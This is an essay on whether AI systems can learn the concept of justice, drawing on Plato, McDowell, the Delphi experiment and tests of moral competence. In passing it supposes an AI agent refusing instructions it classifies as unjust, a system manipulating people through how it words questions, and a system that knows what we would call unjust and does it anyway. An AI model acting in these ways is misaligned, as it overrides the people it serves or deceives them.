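Whether tacit skill is enough depends on the concept. Someone who can reliably recognize cats rarely needs to defend the judgment, and can ask a zoologist about a cat-like animal such as a genet. A person who loses a court case is entitled to ask why, and "I know it when I see it" is not an adequate answer. Tacit skill is also least reliable, and an account most useful, in unusual cases such as returning a sword to a friend who has gone mad, where the features that normally go with just acts give the wrong result. So Plato's demand for an account seems too strict for CAT and about right for JUSTICE, even if we allow that people who can't meet it know something.

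Tacit knowledge might also be connected to the ability to give an account. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published work on internal representations that a model can put into words. If a model could report the structure that produces its verdicts, it would have the beginnings of an account and not just a knack. Researchers could check such a report by changing the structure, as Meng and colleagues did in their Eiffel Tower experiment. If the verdicts changed but the stated reasons didn't, those reasons would not be what produced the verdicts.

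## Justice as a concept learned from human judgements

At the start of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus says the main benefit of wealth is being able to die without having cheated anyone or owing a sacrifice to a god or money to a man. Socrates asks whether justice is then simply telling the truth and returning what one has received. As a counterexample, he describes a man who lends his weapons to a friend and then goes mad. Cephalus agrees that the friend should neither return the weapons nor tell him the whole truth.

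Cephalus had probably generalised from the cases he knew. Paul Shorey explains in a note to his translation that banks were rare, so returning something left for safekeeping was the typical example of a just act throughout antiquity. Someone who learned about justice from such examples would have seen many cases that fitted the rule and perhaps none that broke it.

### A rule that fits every ordinary debt

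A small classifier with two inputs would make the same mistake, and we can calculate why. The first input is 1 if the borrower returns the item and 0 if he keeps it. The second is 1 if the owner is mad and 0 if he is sane. The classifier classifies the act as just when the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant exceeds 0.

If every owner in the training data is sane, the input for madness is always 0, so training leaves that input's weight at its starting value, which we can take to be 0. The classifier then judges every ordinary debt correctly, but its answers don't change when the owner is mad.

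Adding cases with mad owners doesn't fix this particular classifier. The constant is *c*, the weight for returning is *r* and the weight for madness is *m*.

| Case | Total | Right answer | Total must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return it to a sane owner | *c* + *r* | Just | Above 0 |
| Keep it from a sane owner | *c* | Unjust | Below 0 |
| Return it to a mad owner | *c* + *r* + *m* | Unjust | Below 0 |
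| Keep it from a mad owner | *c* + *m* | Just | Above 0 |

The totals in the top and bottom rows add up to 2*c* + *r* + *m*, and so do the totals in the middle rows. The first sum must be above 0 and the second below 0, so no weights can satisfy both. Returning the weapons counts in favour of an act in one setting and against it in the other (another case of the compresence of opposites), and a weighted sum can't reverse an input's effect in this way. A network with one more layer can learn all four cases.

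Even that network might learn the wrong lesson, because madness isn't the reason to keep something back. You should return a mad friend's coat if he asks for it on a cold night, but not a sane friend's sword if he wants it to kill his brother. More data could correct these errors if the examples varied madness and danger separately. A learner could work out all these cases without further examples if they understood that part of what makes returning things just is that it normally benefits the owner and harms nobody.

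Polemarchus also tries to repair the definition. He quotes the poet Simonides, who said that it is just to give each person what is due. Polemarchus takes this to mean benefiting friends and harming enemies, so a friend who left gold for safekeeping is not due its return if getting it back would harm him. Socrates points out that people misjudge their friends, and Polemarchus adds that a friend must really be good as well as seem so. Both repairs correct the definition in response to a counterexample, as extra training data would correct a model.

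Socrates' last and more general objection is that it is never just to harm anyone. He argues that harming people makes them worse, which for a human being means less just, and that justice can't make people unjust any more than heat can chill things. This conclusion applies even to cases that nobody has mentioned, but the first step is doubtful, because a fine harms the person who pays it and needn't make them less just.

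### Plato's account in Book IV

In Book IV of the Republic, Plato defines justice by how the parts of a city or soul are ordered, not by listing kinds of act. A city is just when its rulers, soldiers and producers each do their own work. A person is just when reason rules, the spirited part of the soul (the source of anger and a sense of honour) supports it, and the appetites obey. Just acts are those that produce or preserve this order. Plato then checks the account against ordinary opinion, saying that someone whose soul is in order would be the last person to embezzle a deposit of gold.

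On this account, returning deposits is a usual result of justice, not its definition, so exceptions don't refute the account. But it also makes justice harder to learn from examples of just acts. One person may return the gold because his soul is in order and another because he is afraid of being caught, and records of who returned what would look the same for both. Text is better in this respect because novels, letters and trial transcripts often discuss people's motives.

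David Sachs objected in 1963 that Plato had changed the subject, because he hadn't shown that people with well-ordered souls avoid theft and fraud, or that people who avoid them have well-ordered souls. A patient, disciplined thief seems to control his appetites. Plato would answer that reason doesn't really rule in the thief, because reason aims at what is good. Even if so, we need to know what is good before we can use Plato's definition to decide a case, and he doesn't tell us in Book IV.

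### One concept, rival conceptions

The economist Amartya Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own, and Carla made it. Each has a serious claim, and adults who know all the facts will disagree about who should get it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explained that such people can still be talking about the same thing because they share a *concept* of justice but hold different *conceptions* of it. They agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. A system that would give the flute to Carla could therefore grasp the concept of justice just as well as one that would give it to Bob.

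Training can easily make a system treat one conception of justice as the only one. Suppose 100 people are asked who should get a flute, and 40 choose Bob, 35 choose Carla and 25 choose Anne. If the researchers keep only the most common answer, the system learns that Bob should get the flute, even though 60 people chose someone else. Training it to predict all three percentages would preserve the disagreement, but not people's reasons for their choices.

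The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that disputes over the proper use of some concepts can never end. He called these concepts "essentially contested" and gave social justice as an example. People on each side value the same complex achievement but weigh its parts differently, and each side has real arguments that don't compel the others. If Gallie is right, there is no agreed answer about justice for a learner to reach, however much data it has.

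A long dispute can end. Many educated people once defended slavery as just, and almost nobody does now. The flute case may be essentially contested while slavery is not, so a learner needs to tell which disagreements are still open.

JUSTICE also differs from CAT because calling something just normally commends it. Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty and courage "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. People can identify cats whether they love or hate them, but it is less obvious that someone with no interest in what people owe one another could identify just acts.

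### Is there a pattern to learn?

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that such a person might be unable to. His target was the view that an evaluative concept is made of two separate parts, a description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the parts were separate, an outsider who saw no point in a community's attitude could still learn which things its word applied to, including new ones.
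2. The outsider could do this only if those things had something in common that anyone could recognise without the attitude.
3. Nothing guarantees that they do. A fair inheritance, a deserved sentence and a refund for a faulty kettle may belong together only in the eyes of someone who cares about what people are owed.
4. So we can't assume that an outsider could learn how to apply the word, or that the parts are separate.

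McDowell accepts that if two acts are alike in every other way, they must be equally just. But this only means that there is a list, perhaps an endless one, of the ways an act can be just. The items may look like a random collection to an outsider.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, often in agreement with each other. If the acts a moral word covers had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the old cases would be no guide to the new ones. They concluded that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

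A defender of McDowell can say that learners rely on shared reactions. Someone without a sense of humour would see little in common among funny things, yet children learn the word "funny" from a few examples because they laugh at much the same things as other people. Jackson and his co-authors could answer that this is still a pattern, since human reactions are facts that a psychologist can study. I think this answer succeeds, but in giving it they would concede an important point to McDowell, that a learner must either have the reactions or be able to predict them in order to follow the pattern.

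A network may also fail to find a pattern that exists. Many different rules fit any limited set of cases, and similar needs and feelings help human learners choose the same one. A network trained only on physical descriptions of acts, each labelled just or unjust, would be in much the same position as McDowell's outsider. A language model has far more evidence, because its training text is full of people's indignation, excuses and apologies. McDowell allows that an outsider might learn the concept by imaginatively adopting the community's point of view.

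Both sides can therefore explain a network that does well on familiar cases, but they differ about cases unlike anything in its training data. On McDowell's view, a network that can't see the point of calling things just should start to misjudge those cases. His critics think a network could judge them correctly with enough examples and a suitable inductive bias.

### Moral Twin Earth

A system may also acquire a different concept depending on whose judgements it learns from. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons explored this in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, modelled on Putnam's planet with XYZ in its rivers. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise one another, but they feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. Horgan and Timmons supposed that our use of "right" tracks what has the best consequences, while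 theirs tracks conformity to certain duties.

If a word refers to whatever regulates people's use of it, their "right" and ours refer to different properties. When we say that an act is right and they say it isn't, we would disagree no more than the two people talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and XYZ do. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly the wrong result, because we would say that the other speakers disagreed with us about what is right.

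The same reasoning applies to a system trained only on ancient Athenian court speeches. Such a system would presumably treat slavery as just. It seems natural to say, as we do of the Athenians, that the system is wrong about justice rather than correct about some other property. On this view, a system trained on another society's judgements would have our concept of justice but a different conception of it.

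But Horgan and Timmons's example depends on what people *do* with moral words. A classifier that only prints "just" or "unjust" isn't deciding how to act or blaming anyone. An AI agent that refuses instructions because it classifies them as unjust is more like the people in the example. Janice Dowell has questioned the method itself, arguing that being competent in our own language doesn't make us reliable about what words mean in an imaginary one. If she is right, the story doesn't show whether the two planets share a concept.

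### The Delphi experiment

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave moral verdicts on situations typed in by the public. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* how they trained Delphi's language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, supplied the judgements.

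Delphi gave acceptable answers to 92.8% of new examples from the same collection. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without seeing any examples and 82.8% after seeing 30. On the harder task of sorting acts as good, bad or a matter of discretion, Delphi scored 80.4%, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common answer. The comparison with GPT-3 slightly favours Delphi, since only Delphi had trained on a huge number of judgements collected in the same way.

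Delphi also responded to changes in context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, doing so to save a child as okay, and doing so to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves, with varying amounts of added context, it was right 88.7% of the time. Cephalus' definition lacked this kind of flexibility. Delphi's results are some evidence that everyday moral judgements contain a pattern that a network can learn.

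Some of the patterns that Delphi learned were not moral ones. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it 16 stories about people breaking social conventions. Delphi judged the behaviour wrong in 11 of them, including one about a man who put ketchup on his Caesar salad. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the data mix moral judgements with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi said that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is true but has nothing to do with morality. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, defend the mixture by citing psychologists who deny that there is a clear line between moral and conventional norms. Even if those psychologists are right, a learner of JUSTICE has to separate what is unjust from what is merely odd or imprudent.

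Rewording a question could change Delphi's answer:

- It disagreed that an action can *never* be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, and also disagreed that such an action *may* be wrong.
- Fraser and colleagues gave it ten differently worded prompts for each of many principles. Its support for the principle that religious traditions are never wrong came to 3.5 out of 10, but its support for the same principle about the scriptures was 10 out of 10.
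- Jiang and colleagues tested about 8,000 statements that various groups have various human rights. Delphi rejected 1.3% of statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", but only 0.2% when the wording was "*should* have the right".

The last result may be less of a failure than it looks, because "have the right" can be a claim about the law or about how the world treats people, and the statement is sometimes false when read either way. The inconsistency about traditions is harder to excuse.

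Averaging may explain some inconsistencies. Suppose three people agree that Ann wronged Ben if and only if she made him a binding promise and broke it.

| | Was the promise binding? | Did she break it? | Did she wrong him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's answers are consistent. A system that learned the majority's answers perfectly would answer that Ann broke a binding promise and that she didn't wrong Ben, although nobody believes both.

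Fraser and colleagues also found that Delphi's answers tended to match the values of young, liberal, well-educated Americans, the group that probably labelled most of the data. An early version called abortion murder and a later one called it acceptable, and millions of Americans would have disagreed with either answer. Delphi also said that it was normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

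Delphi's designers describe it as a model of what people *think* is right, rather than of what is right. They compare their method to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding the principles behind competent people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that we should also use the principles to correct our judgements, revising both until they fit, a state he called "reflective equilibrium". Delphi's method included only the first step, so it had no way to correct any prejudice its crowdworkers shared.

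### Testing for competence

Delphi's score measures how often its verdicts agree with people's. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, argues that this isn't enough. It distinguishes moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A system might perform well without being competent if it relied on a question's wording, and that wording happened to be a good clue to the appropriate answer.

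Competence matters partly because it helps us predict what a system will do in untested cases. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the paper's co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, gives the example of deciding who should receive organ transplants. It quotes the paper's claim that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

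Plato's story about the weapons would be a poor test of competence because any large language model has probably read it. A better test would change details of the story, some relevant to the verdict and some not. The verdict should change if the owner has recovered his sanity, or if he lent a coat instead of a sword. It should stay the same if the sword becomes a hunting rifle, if the friend becomes a neighbour, or if the user hints at wanting a different answer. If a model passed many such tests, it would be hard to explain its success by memorisation alone.

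Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* says that existing tests define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same kinds of model. Many of these tests adapt questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. One of them, MoralBench, measures how models respond to six kinds of moral concern. The results may show which values a model favours, but someone can have unusual values and still be good at spotting what is relevant to a case.

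Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that use ready-made scenarios in which the morally relevant facts are obvious. The leading models they tested generally did better than ordinary people on these scenarios. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. This gives some support to McDowell, since picking out what matters is the part of the task that he thinks requires a learner to see the point. But distracting details cause difficulty outside ethics too, and later models may cope better.

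Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, raise a related concern that existing tests may not assess the moral reasoning that AI advisers and agents need in practice. For example, a user who asks for advice about a will may not mention that one of the children gave up a job to look after the dying parent, and a competent adviser would know to ask about such circumstances.

### When the truths don't fit together

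Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that morality may be harder for language models than other subjects because moral truths may not fit together in the same way. In most subjects, truths are consistent and support one another, so those a model has learned can help it correct errors and fill gaps. If its training text says that a cat was born in 2015 and died in 2012, one of the dates must be wrong. If the text never mentions whether Siamese cats have livers, the model can work it out from what the text says about mammals.

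Queloz doubts that moral truths fit together as neatly. There are many values, they can conflict, and there may be no common scale on which to weigh them. Carla can have a real claim to the flute because she made it without Bob's claim being mistaken. A learner who treated the conflict as an error and deleted one claim would lose something true. The less systematic morality is, the less help a model gets from the rest of what it has learned.

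Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that shows the appeal of the opposite assumption, that moral verdicts should be consistent. It splits a situation into parts, gathers verdicts on each part from Delphi and from a short list of moral rules, and looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict one another. For mass genocide "in order to achieve a greater good", it could discard a misleading verdict and keep the condemnation. Consistency helps in that example, but it would help less with the flute, where each of the conflicting claims is reasonable.

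Queloz's argument applies only to the extent that morality is unsystematic, and morality is at least partly systematic. Courts try to treat like cases alike, and people often give up a moral view when someone shows them that it conflicts with another. A model could also learn to report a conflict without resolving it. Queloz would probably accept this, since he concludes that people must decide more for themselves where values conflict. An AI system can tell the parents what each child's claim is, but the parents still have to decide which claim matters more to their family.

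### Extending justice to new cases

If AI systems do make such choices, they will have to apply moral concepts to situations that nobody had in mind when writing the training data. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) sees this as one of the main purposes of philosophy. We apply a concept to familiar cases by habit, much as a network does from its training data, and philosophical reflection helps us extend it to unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

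He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. For example, our existing moral practices may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. We could still care a great deal about having the concept extended in the way we would endorse after reflection, even though we can't say exactly what that way is. Teaching this to an AI system would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

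An AI system might end up with a concept slightly different from ours. Carlsmith's example is "schmonesty", which overlaps heavily with honesty but differs in unusual cases. He argues that this needn't be dangerous, because a system only has to be right about the cases it will actually meet. The oddest cases also often matter least, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

His main exception is manipulation. A highly capable system could predict how people will respond to each wording of a question. It couldn't simply ask them whether a certain way of influencing them was acceptable, because their answer would depend on how it asked. Justice may sometimes raise the same difficulty. A system that proposed a new way of sharing a resource could probably describe the proposal so that most people would call it fair.

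One reader replied that much human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree. Developers would then have to choose between imposing one tradition on everyone and reproducing them all, errors included. This is a serious problem for the idea of extending concepts as "we" would. Carlsmith grants that different people might reach different conclusions even after reflection, and says that deciding whose philosophy an AI should follow is like deciding whose values it should serve. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how to decide either.

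### Understanding why, and caring

Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that knowing *that* an act is unjust is different from understanding *why*. A child can know that it is unjust to keep the extra change a shopkeeper gives them by mistake because a reliable parent said so. Understanding why involves several abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right verdict in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. On Hills's view, being told the answer is not enough to gain these abilities.

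Paulina Sliwa replies that understanding why is just knowing the reasons. If so, people can pass it on like other knowledge, and a language model that learns the reasons from text isn't missing anything special. Hills and Sliwa may disagree less about AI than about people, because both would want to know whether the model can use the reasons in a new case. None of the abilities Hills lists requires a particular kind of mind, so researchers could test a model for them.

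Cephalus has the concept of justice without this kind of understanding, but a learner without that understanding is more likely to withhold the mad friend's coat as well as his sword.

Some philosophers think that having the concept of justice requires caring about justice, because nobody can sincerely judge an act unjust without being at least slightly motivated to avoid it. R. M. Hare said that someone who correctly calls acts unjust without any such motivation may be using the word in inverted commas, to mean what other people call unjust. Delphi seems to fit this description well, since its designers trained it to predict what people would say.

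Critics reply with the example of an amoralist, who knows that fraud is unjust but doesn't care. Depression can also take away people's motivation without apparently making them forget what justice is. Michael Smith, who defends a link between moral judgement and motivation, compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. He says we can disagree about whether this person has colour concepts, so using the words reliably doesn't settle whether someone has the concepts. But the comparison doesn't show that the amoralist lacks moral concepts.

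Whether having the concept of justice requires caring about justice affects how we describe a danger that Carlsmith discusses. He expects advanced AI systems to become *capable* of extending our concepts as we would, and worries more about whether they will be *disposed* to do so. A system with the capability but not the disposition would know which acts we would call unjust on reflection and do them anyway. If having the concept requires caring, this system has only a very accurate theory of how we use the word "justice"; otherwise, it grasps justice as well as we do but is unjust.
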